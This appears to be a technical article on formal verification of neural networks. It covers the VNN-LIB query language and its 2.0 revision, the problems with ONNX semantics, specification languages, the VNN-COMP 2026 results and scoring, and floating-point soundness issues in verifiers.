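The operator comes before its arguments, so the first line means X₀ ≥ −1. The last line uses ≥ instead of > because some verifiers reject strict inequalities. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate, a 2026 competition entry, could not read them. An unsat answer to this version proves that y is always below 0.6, which is slightly more than the designer claimed.

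VNN-LIB 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. However, an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB file leaves out the network. An SMT solver given only the three assertions above would return sat, for example with X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 1, because nothing in them connects Y₀ to X₀. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the separation is deliberate, because it lets a verifier work on the same model file that developers deploy instead of a translation of it.

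The file describes a counterexample, so the author has to negate the property by hand. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose a classifier should label an image as class 3 out of ten. A counterexample needs only one other class to score at least as high, so the nine comparisons go inside an "or":

```
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_3) (>= Y_1 Y_3) ... (>= Y_9 Y_3)))
```

If the query used "and" instead of "or", the verifier would search for an image on which all nine other classes score at least as high as class 3. Such images are much rarer, so the verifier could return unsat for a network that is not robust. ACAS Xu Property 3 does need "and", because it is violated only when clear of conflict scores no higher than any other advisory.

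### What version 1.0 lacked

The first version had no formal definition of its syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants of the language. It also had no formal semantics, meaning a rule that turns each file into one exact mathematical question. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the question in the file, or that a program that generates or simplifies queries preserves their meaning. A file's author also could not specify whether the verifier should use real or floating-point numbers.

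The files are also long because every input needs its own lower and upper bound. A box around a 784-pixel MNIST image takes 1,568 inequalities. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness query that takes a couple of thousand lines to encode a single line of mathematics.

Version 1.0 also assumes one network with one input array and one output array, and gives no access to hidden neurons. Authors whose properties did not fit had to change the network. Ladner and colleagues reproduce several benchmark descriptions that show how:

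- LinearizeNN compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. Its authors added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a layer that computes the linear function.
- ml4acopf checks predictions for a power grid against physical constraints that contain sines and cosines. VNN-LIB does not support these functions, so the authors built the constraints into the network as extra layers.
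- NN4Sys includes learned database indexes. The original design is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction decides which one runs next. The authors trained a single larger network instead.

The first two changes leave the original computation intact inside a bigger network. In NN4Sys, however, a proof applies to the replacement, not to the tree of networks it replaces. According to Roy and colleagues, merging several models into one file has another disadvantage when the file contains two copies of the same network, because the verifier cannot reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

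### ONNX has no formal semantics

A verifier needs a network file with a clear meaning as well as a precise property. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation described convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The quoted sentence does not define the output. For other operators, the documentation refers to libraries such as NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow for details.

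ONNX leaves open both the order of operations and the method of calculation. A convolution can use an explicit loop, a matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform, among other methods, and each can round differently. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of method on GPUs varied unpredictably.

A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of the part of ONNX that matters for safety-related systems. Roy and colleagues report that by 2026 the group had not announced a release date.

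### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt, one of the language's designers, announced the new version in December 2025. A query now begins with the version number, then declares the networks, and ends with the assertions. After the version line, the ramp query is:

```
(declare-network ramp
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.6))
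```

The `[1]` in each declaration means an array with one element, and `X[0]` is that element, since counting starts at zero. The declarations describe only the form of the network's inputs and outputs. The user connects the name `ramp` to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, so the query still works if someone exports the model again with different internal names.

A declaration can list several inputs and outputs, for example an image and its metadata. It can also name a hidden result in the network so that assertions can constrain it.

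The type `real` allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers. If the type were `float32`, the query would refer to 32-bit floating-point values and the verifier would have to account for rounding. Most verifiers reason over the reals, and Roy and colleagues did not want the standard to exclude them. They require whoever writes the query to choose `real` explicitly, because the result may be unsound for the network that actually runs.

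#### How a query gets its meaning

Defining the semantics of VNN-LIB was difficult because it depends on ONNX, which has none and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything that a model format has to supply: its number types, its arrays, its models, names for intermediate results, rules for checking types, and the mathematical function that each model computes. They then define VNN-LIB in terms of the items on the list. A query with network declarations N and assertions A means:

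given the models M, is there an input X such that every assertion in A is true in Δ(N, M, X)?

Δ(N, M, X) contains the inputs and all the hidden and output values that the models compute from them. When ONNX adds a number type, only the list of number types for that version changes, and the definition of VNN-LIB stays the same. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the model file.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant, which checked that the definition's parts are consistent with one another. But the meaning of a query is only as exact as the function that the model format supplies, and nobody has written that function down for ONNX. The new standard separates this problem from the query language but does not solve it.

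The user still has to negate the property. Assertions must also still refer to array elements one at a time, so the query for an MNIST image needs as many bounds as before.

### A query about two networks

Monotonicity is a property that version 1.0 could not express directly. A network with one input is monotonic if a larger input never gives a smaller output:

for all x, x′: x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

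Developers want this from a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, for instance, where more wear should never increase the estimate. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network. For the ramp, it is:

```
(declare-network ramp
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network copy
  (equal-to ramp)
  (declare-input C real [1])
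  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (>= A[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line means both declarations use the same model file. The ramp never falls as its input rises, so the answer is unsat.

Separate bounds on the two copies are not enough to prove this. However many times a verifier halves the intervals for A and C, some case on the sloping part of the ramp will have both in the same short interval, say from 0.2 to 0.3. Separate bounds then allow B = 0.3 and D = 0.2, which looks like a violation. The verifier has to use the constraint A ≤ C. Between 0 and 0.5 the ReLU states are fixed, so B = A and D = C, and B − D = A − C is never positive. Ladner and colleagues report that the PyRAT team relied on zonotopes for such queries, since the shared symbols in zonotopes can record relations between the inputs.

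Equivalence queries use `isomorphic-to` instead of `equal-to`, which means that the two models have the same graph but may have different weights. Suppose the second network is the ramp with its bias rounded from −0.5 to −2/3. To check whether the outputs stay within 0.1 of each other, the query sets the two inputs equal and asserts that the outputs differ by more than 0.1:

```
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
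(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) 0.1) (> (- D[0] B[0]) 0.1)))
```

This is sat, because at x = 1 the outputs are 1/2 and 2/3. The difference never exceeds 1/6, so with a limit of 0.2 the query would be unsat.

Roy and colleagues expect the two keywords to make verification much faster, because a verifier can transfer bounds from one network to the other. However, the type rules require both sides of a comparison to have the same type, so a query cannot directly compare the `float32` output of an original network with the integer output of its quantised version. Declaring everything as `real` avoids the type error, but it also allows the verifier to leave out the rounding that the comparison may be meant to examine.

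### Adoption in 2026

Switching to VNN-LIB 2.0 is fairly easy. Its designers supplied parsers for C++, Python and Julia, which *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) describes as 2 to 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing verifiers. A verifier doesn't have to support every new feature. The standard includes a command that makes a verifier list the features it supports, and the VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these lists automatically.

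In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track were available in both versions of the language. Four of the six in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one on monotonic and one on isomorphic ACAS Xu networks. These four made up 200 of the 3,618 queries, or about 6%. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers could handle most of the version 2.0 benchmarks and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

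In its first year, the new format was widely available, but the great majority of queries did not need it. The properties that motivated it are still a small part of the competition.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB is a language for verifiers, and even version 2.0 is awkward for people. Two higher-level languages let a user write the property in a more natural form and generate the queries from it. In Vehicle, the claim about the ramp looks roughly like this:

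```
@network
ramp : Tensor Rat [1] -> Tensor Rat [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x . -1 <= x ! 0 <= 1 => ramp x ! 0 <= 0.6
```

`Rat` means rational numbers, and `x ! 0` means the first element of x. The property is written in its positive form, with "for all", and Vehicle's compiler negates it to produce the query.

Vehicle is a functional programming language with dependent types, so a type can include the size of an array. The compiler can therefore reject a specification that gives a 28-by-28 image to a network with a different input size, before any verifier runs. The user can also write a robustness condition once and have the compiler apply it to every image in a dataset. In Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a single command connects the specification to an ONNX network, files of images and labels, a value for ε, and Marabou as the verifier.

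CAISAR, developed largely at the French research institute CEA-List, has a language based on WhyML, which software engineers use to verify ordinary programs. CAISAR can load datasets and handle several networks at once. Cordeiro and colleagues compare CAISAR with Vehicle. CAISAR works with many more verifiers and can combine them, but its types cannot include array sizes. Vehicle can export a proven property to Agda, where the user can prove properties of the larger program that contains the network.

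Compiling such a language to VNN-LIB is harder than it looks, because VNN-LIB has variables only for values in the network. Suppose a network's inputs are the sum X₀ = a + b and the difference X₁ = a − b of two speeds, and the property requires both speeds to be positive. A compiler could declare a and b as extra variables in SMT-LIB, but in VNN-LIB it has to eliminate them. The conditions a > 0 and b > 0 then become X₀ + X₁ > 0 and X₀ − X₁ > 0.

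### The embedding gap

People think about a system in terms of speeds, temperatures or yes-or-no answers, while its network receives a list of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference the embedding gap. They describe the program as a function e that converts real-world quantities into network inputs, the network f, a function u that converts the outputs back, and the surrounding code s. A proof about the whole program then has three steps:

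1. The network f has some property Ξ.
2. If a network has property Ξ, then the combination of e, the network and u has some property Φ, stated in real-world terms.
3. If that combination has property Φ, the whole program has the property the user wanted.

A verifier carries out only the first step, and an error in the second can make a correct proof worthless. Suppose the ramp's input is a scaled temperature, x = (t − 20)/20, and the designer wants a guarantee for temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees. The correct bounds are −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. If the designer forgets the scaling and writes 10 ≤ x ≤ 30, the verifier still returns unsat, because the ramp's output is 0.5 throughout that range. But the network never receives inputs in that range, so the proof guarantees nothing about its behaviour in use.

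The usual protection is to include the conversion in the specification. CAISAR's change notes mention a new version of its ACAS Xu example with explicit functions that scale the inputs and convert the outputs back, which brings the example closer to the original properties. Vehicle goes further by letting the user state the property in real-world terms, along with the conversion functions e and u, and then generating the queries for the network.

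Even with the right conversion, a box usually contains points that don't correspond to any real input. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. An exact query would require x = 0 or x = 1, but each such "or" can double the number of cases, just as an unstable ReLU does, so most authors write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. An unsat answer remains valid, because the interval includes 0 and 1. A sat answer may not matter, because the counterexample could be at x = 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

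For example, if the ramp's input is only 0 or 1, its output is always 0 or 0.5, and the claim "y is at most 0.1 or at least 0.4" is true. The claim is false if the input can be anywhere in the interval, since x = 0.25 gives y = 0.25.

For images and text, the box can also be too small. The safeNLP benchmark represents each sentence as a point in 30 dimensions and draws the smallest box around a sentence and a set of automatically generated rewordings. A rewording that the generator did not produce may fall outside this box, even though most points inside it probably correspond to no sentence.

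### What is a proof of local robustness worth?

At least eight of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test whether a network's answer stays correct when the pixels of a chosen image change slightly. Critics can object that passing these tests is weak evidence of safety. The underlying difficulty, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is that a specification should cover the inputs the network will meet in operation, which they call the data manifold, but in most cases nobody can define that set. The most common substitute is a set of small boxes around the training images.

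A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these boxes. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right turns some pixels at its edges from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The boxes in the MNIST tests described earlier usually allow a change of 0.1 or less, so a proof of robustness does not cover the same digit in a slightly different position or another person's handwriting. Real failures are also more likely to come from fog, an unusual camera angle or an unfamiliar object than from independent noise in every pixel.

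Robustness can be defended as a minimum requirement. If an imperceptible change to an image makes a car's vision system miss a pedestrian, the network is faulty however well it performs otherwise, and a robustness query can detect this without a definition of a pedestrian. A counterexample demonstrates such a fault, so it is more informative than a proof, which rules out only one kind of fault around one image. The proof is more useful when an attacker can choose the input, because attackers look for the rare inputs that ordinary testing misses.

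Results on many images can also support an estimate for new ones. In the tests behind one 2026 benchmark, a network classified 83.54% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% were also robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel. If new images come from the same source as the test images, about two-thirds of them should also be correctly classified and provably robust, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. This estimate extends beyond the known images that the boxes cover, but it does not extend to fog, because foggy images do not resemble the test set.

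Another response is to verify changes that occur in practice. In one competition benchmark, a generative network produces the input to an MNIST classifier. The generator slants a given digit by a variable amount, so a box around that amount covers slanted digits that lie far apart in pixel space. The proof then depends on how faithfully the generator reproduces real slanted digits. The MetaRoom benchmark uses images of indoor scenes from a moving camera, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A realistic kind of change does not help much if the verifier can handle only a minute amount of it.

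The objection is weakest for networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The cersyve benchmark covers controllers with two to six inputs, and its queries test whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, not just near sampled ones. An unsat result means that the controller keeps the simulated system safe when it starts from any state that the network certifies as safe. This still assumes that the simulation matches the real machine. Engineers can test that assumption by measurement, but they have no such test for whether a collection of boxes contains every picture of a pedestrian.

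## Which verifiers exist, and how do they compare?

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which tested them all on the same queries. The entries include most of the tools described so far.

### The tools by method

The table is based on the teams' own descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce in the competition report. The hardware column gives the type of machine each team chose, and the last column lists licences a user may need.

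| Verifier | Developed at | Main method | Machine | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | linear bounds, branch and bound | GPU | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Bright | University of Kent | linear bounds, branch and bound | GPU | Gurobi |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | layer-by-layer bounds, branch and bound | GPU | Gurobi (optional) |
| Agate | independent | intervals, input splitting | GPU | none |
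| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | attack, then linear bounds without splitting | CPU | none |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | zonotopes | GPU | closed source, free for academic research |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | zonotopes | GPU | MATLAB |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | star sets | GPU | MATLAB |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | star sets | GPU | none |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | star sets | CPU | Gurobi (optional) |
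| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | DPLL(T) with network abstraction | GPU | Gurobi |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | a mixture of the above | GPU | Gurobi |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | sampling and optimisation | CPU | none |

α,β-CROWN accepts convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks with many activation functions. Bright uses similar bounds but so far supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Its developers intend it for research, so users can easily add their own rules for choosing splits.

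The two zonotope tools are PyRAT and CORA. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. CORA can also analyse a network that controls a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance for some time.

NNV and its Python successor n2v, which does not need MATLAB, are star-set tools. For large networks, both also offer conformal prediction, a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, so an unsat answer from this method is not a proof.

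NeuralSAT was the only SMT-style entrant. Marabou did not compete in 2026, and Kaulen and colleagues do not list it among the seven tools ranked in 2025. Researchers still build on Marabou, for example in PICID, and the competition still uses a benchmark its team proposed.

SobolBox samples the network and uses optimisation to look for more extreme outputs. It answers unsat if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. It does not calculate guaranteed bounds, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

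### How VNN-COMP scores

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a workshop in 2019 and first took place in 2020, according to its website. The organisers now run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines that cost about the same. In 2026, ten tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

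Each query has its own time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related queries. The scoring has three steps:

1. A correct answer, sat or unsat, earns 10 points. A wrong answer costs 150, and "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing.
2. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 for it, and the others get scores in proportion. A negative total counts as 0.
3. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

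One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than 15-in-16 chance of being right. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the verifier meets the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 1 second, α,β-CROWN 2.4 and NNV 98, and each earned 10 points.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered sat must produce a valid counterexample. An unsat answer therefore counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. Under this rule, SobolBox received full marks on the LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench benchmarks, although its 79 unsat answers there were not proofs.

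### The results of 2026

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | Queries solved | Proofs (unsat) | Counterexamples (sat) | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 2 |
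| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 5 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 4 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | |

The tools differ much more in how many proofs they find than in how many counterexamples. n2v found 88% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but less than a third as many proofs. Agate came last, but this is weak evidence about its method because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

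α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the 65-point gap between them comes from a single benchmark of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of these queries and Vibecheck for 22, which was worth 39 points.

The same two tools led the extended track, which had six benchmarks. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six, for a total of 600. Vibecheck scored 574 and PyRAT 478.

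### SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline, to find out how many queries a non-expert could settle with simple techniques and modest hardware. It solved 46% of the queries in the regular track without case splitting, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. It came closest to α,β-CROWN in finding counterexamples, with 85% as many.

A single benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 823 of its 1,551 answers. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of the queries and α,β-CROWN 91%.

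Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between modern verifiers. The malware-classification benchmark malbeware looks like one of them, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 queries. On the CORA team's benchmark, SuperSimple solved 147 queries, while the best tools solved 152. The image benchmarks cifar100 and tinyimagenet still distinguish well between verifiers. SuperSimple proved no properties on either, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively.

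### Vibecheck, written with an AI agent

Vibecheck came second in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning produced by instructing an AI system instead of writing the code by hand.

It solved 98% as many queries as α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, which Bak introduced in a 2021 paper and which scored 489.3. The scores exaggerate the difference in quality, because nnenum does not use a GPU and the team entered it in only about half of the benchmarks.

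Most of Vibecheck's components were already known: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN. Its developers describe only the GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result is therefore good evidence that experts with an AI agent can quickly combine published methods into a competitive verifier, but much weaker evidence that an agent can invent better ones.

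Two circumstances probably helped. Bak is a general chair of the competition and has built verifiers for years, so he could judge what the agent produced. Many of the benchmarks also date from earlier competitions, so the team could test against published results. Vibecheck may do less well on networks that do not resemble the benchmarks.

### Rankings since 2020

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. All seven tools ranked in 2025 returned in 2026, and their order relative to one another barely changed: PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT, and NNV overtook CORA.

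These changes in rank don't necessarily reflect better or worse algorithms. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and PyRAT switched from a machine without a GPU to one with one. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so unless the team forgot to update its entry, NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth may have come entirely from changes in the competition and in rival verifiers.

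The scoring method can also determine the order of verifiers with close scores. Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scheme for 2025 that would have swapped NNV and nnenum, which placed fifth and sixth.

### What a place in the ranking depends on

#### Weights and penalties

Every benchmark counts equally towards the final score, whatever its size. For a tool that solves all 12 Cersyve queries, each correct answer is worth 8.3 points, while an answer on safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries, is worth less than 0.1. Counting solved queries instead would give large benchmarks more weight, because safeNLP alone makes up almost a third of the track.

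Scores also depend on which other tools compete. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT returned unsat on all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN on 123, so α,β-CROWN scored only 61.5. Without ACT, the same 123 answers would have scored 100. No tool found a counterexample on this benchmark, so none of ACT's answers there were refuted, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of penalties. It solved 963 safeNLP queries but lost all its points there because 86 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

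#### Skipped benchmarks

A tool scores nothing on benchmarks it does not enter, so the ranking favours tools that enter more of them. Bright entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks and came seventh. The next table adds up the scores on those 11 alone.

| Verifier | Score on Bright's 11 benchmarks | Place overall |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,099 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,098 | 2 |
| Bright | 1,001 | 7 |
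| PyRAT | 995 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 948 | 4 |
| NNV | 811 | 5 |

On the networks it supports, Bright was about as good as PyRAT and clearly better than NNV, although NNV finished two places above it overall. For a user with an ordinary ReLU classifier, this comparison is more relevant than the overall ranking.

#### Tuning

Teams choose their own tools' settings and can use different ones for each benchmark. In 2025, they had to fix these settings before the organisers published the final test queries, so they could tune a tool to a kind of problem but not to the exact queries. The NNV team selects a method for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for any other purpose.

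A new user without expertise in tuning verifiers may get worse results than the ranking suggests. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, which would make its results easier to reproduce on new problems. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

#### Who chooses the benchmarks

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Teams therefore have an incentive to favour problems that their own tools can handle. Even so, the 2026 regular track included some that most tools failed on. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any property on lsnc_relu, a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, and ten of the 13 tools solved none of the traffic-sign queries.

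Several teams also proposed benchmarks, but they gained no obvious advantage from it. CORA had the eighth-best score on the CORA benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN solved more queries than any other tool but lost first place because of one wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first on another benchmark even though Kaulen had chosen 18 of that benchmark's 60 queries because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them within 1,000 seconds.

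Many of the VNN-COMP organisers also compete. The general chairs are Bak and Taylor Johnson, who works on NNV and n2v, and the evaluation chairs include members of the CORA team. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the calculations.

### Would a combination of verifiers do better?

Matthias König and colleagues found that the leading verifiers solve different queries. Running several could therefore settle more queries than running only the best one.

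PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved similar numbers of queries in 2026, but on different benchmarks. PyRAT solved more on the computer-systems benchmark nn4sys (163 against 121) and on safeNLP (1,047 against 963), while NeuralSAT solved more on cifar100 (137 against 119) and tinyimagenet (136 against 110). Using the better of the two on each benchmark would have solved 2,785 queries, 106 more than PyRAT alone. Running both on every query might have solved more still, since they may solve different queries within the same benchmark.

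Adding other tools to α,β-CROWN helps less, at least on these benchmarks. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsolved, which is the most any combination could gain. For 77 of those, the vision-transformer queries, only ACT's uncontradicted answers might help. On the other 23 benchmarks, another tool solved more queries than α,β-CROWN only on tinyimagenet, where Vibecheck solved one more. The gain could be larger on new problems for which nobody has tuned α,β-CROWN.

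Some users may also choose a lower-ranked tool because they don't have a GPU. nnenum ran without one and solved every query on LinearizeNN and on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts. It also solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, but gave one wrong answer on that benchmark.

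## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A verifier's answer can be wrong even when its method has been proved sound, because the proof doesn't cover the program that implements the method. The program may contain a bug, or rounding in its calculations may make a bound slightly too tight. Even a correct analysis may not apply to the deployed network, because the verifier analyses a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step.

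These errors need different remedies. Exact arithmetic would remove the rounding inside the verifier, but the proof would still be about the real-number network. Reluplex and most later verifiers gave up exact arithmetic for speed.

### The order of additions

Suppose the last layer of a classifier adds three contributions, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The classifier chooses class A if the total is above 0.6 and class B otherwise. In exact arithmetic the total is 0.6, so it chooses B. In double-precision floating point, its choice depends on which two numbers the device adds first.

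| Order | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | A |
| (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.2 | 0.6000000000000001 | A |
| (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.1 | 0.6 | B |

The totals differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, so the order matters here only because the score is right at the boundary. Rounding causes larger errors when large numbers cancel, as in the earlier example with 10⁸.

A verifier's bounds are subject to the same rounding. Careful verifiers round outwards, moving each lower bound down and each upper bound up to the next number the format can represent, so the range still contains the exact result. Verifiers that use a mixed-integer solver also depend on how that solver rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* cites a 2021 study that exploited a solver's numerical errors to mislead a complete verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard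 (2020) had already found efficient ways to produce inputs that proved two verifiers unsound.

### When the deployed network behaves differently

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but not for those on the device that runs the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that a range can contain the exact result but not the result the device computes. For example, an interval calculation that adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order gets exactly 1, so rounding doesn't widen the range. A device that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, then −2⁵³, gets 0 in double precision.

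Szász and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of the property. They define the output of a deployed network at a given input as the set of all results the device might produce, since parallel hardware can change the order of operations from run to run. The property holds only if every result in the set satisfies it. For the classifier above, the set contains both 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001, so the claim that it always chooses B is false. They know of no verifier that is sound in this sense when the order can vary, and they argue that such verification takes much more computation.

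They also tested existing verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in a particular deployment environment, and all the verifiers could be misled. They show that the deployed network can differ arbitrarily from the analysed one. The tests do not measure how often ordinary networks are affected, because the test networks were built to deceive. In the C-code tests by Manino and colleagues, sat answers nearly always remained valid, which suggests that rounding rarely changes the outcome by accident. The risk is greater if the network comes from someone the user has no reason to trust.

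One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which quantised networks use, because its rounding errors have a known limit. Another is to account for rounding errors in the guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does this for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count the "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each verifier in the regular track, where CE means counterexample. The last column of the table comes from their results for individual benchmarks.

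| Verifier | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generators) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

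The label covers several errors, some much more serious than others. A verifier may have answered unsat when a counterexample exists, in which case a user would trust a faulty network. It may also have answered sat with an invalid counterexample or none at all, which is less serious because anyone can detect it.

Agate's penalties are mostly of the less serious kind. Its developer blames the late bug in writing out counterexamples, which fits the results on safeNLP, where 662 queries have known counterexamples and Agate received 661 penalties. The bug may not explain every penalty, however. Agate also received one on nn4sys, where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. If those proofs are right, there was no counterexample for Agate to write out.

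SobolBox's two errors look more serious. On cGAN it found 10 of the 12 known counterexamples, and it was probably penalised for answering unsat on the other two, since its sampling method can miss counterexamples. For most of the other verifiers, the counts do not show which kind of error occurred.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright received no penalties, but this is weak evidence of soundness, because the organisers accept an unsat answer unless another tool refutes it. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Marabou reported every query on a vision-transformer benchmark as proved in 2023, and no other participant found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 unsat answers on the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark also went unrefuted and could also be false. The benchmark's designers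 had removed the queries for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

### Checking a counterexample

Even a sat answer can be hard to check when the counterexample is close to a limit. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, which changed the query being answered. Suppose a query asks whether the ramp's output can reach 0.4 when x is between −1 and 0.39995. The output equals x in the upper part of that range, so it can't reach 0.4, and the correct answer is unsat. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on every constraint, x = 0.4 would be allowed, and sat would also be correct.

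In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They ran each submitted input through the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and ignored whatever output the verifier had reported. The result depends on the input:

- If the input and the computed output both satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample is valid, and verifiers that answered unsat are penalised.
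- If the input is exact but the output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against an unsat answer.
- If the input is outside its limits by any amount, the answer counts as incorrect.

In the ramp query, x = 0.4 is now incorrect. The input x = 0.39995 is allowed, and its output misses 0.4 by 0.00005, so a verifier that submitted it would get full points. So would a verifier that answered unsat. Opposite answers can therefore still both earn points, but a near miss no longer establishes that the query is sat.

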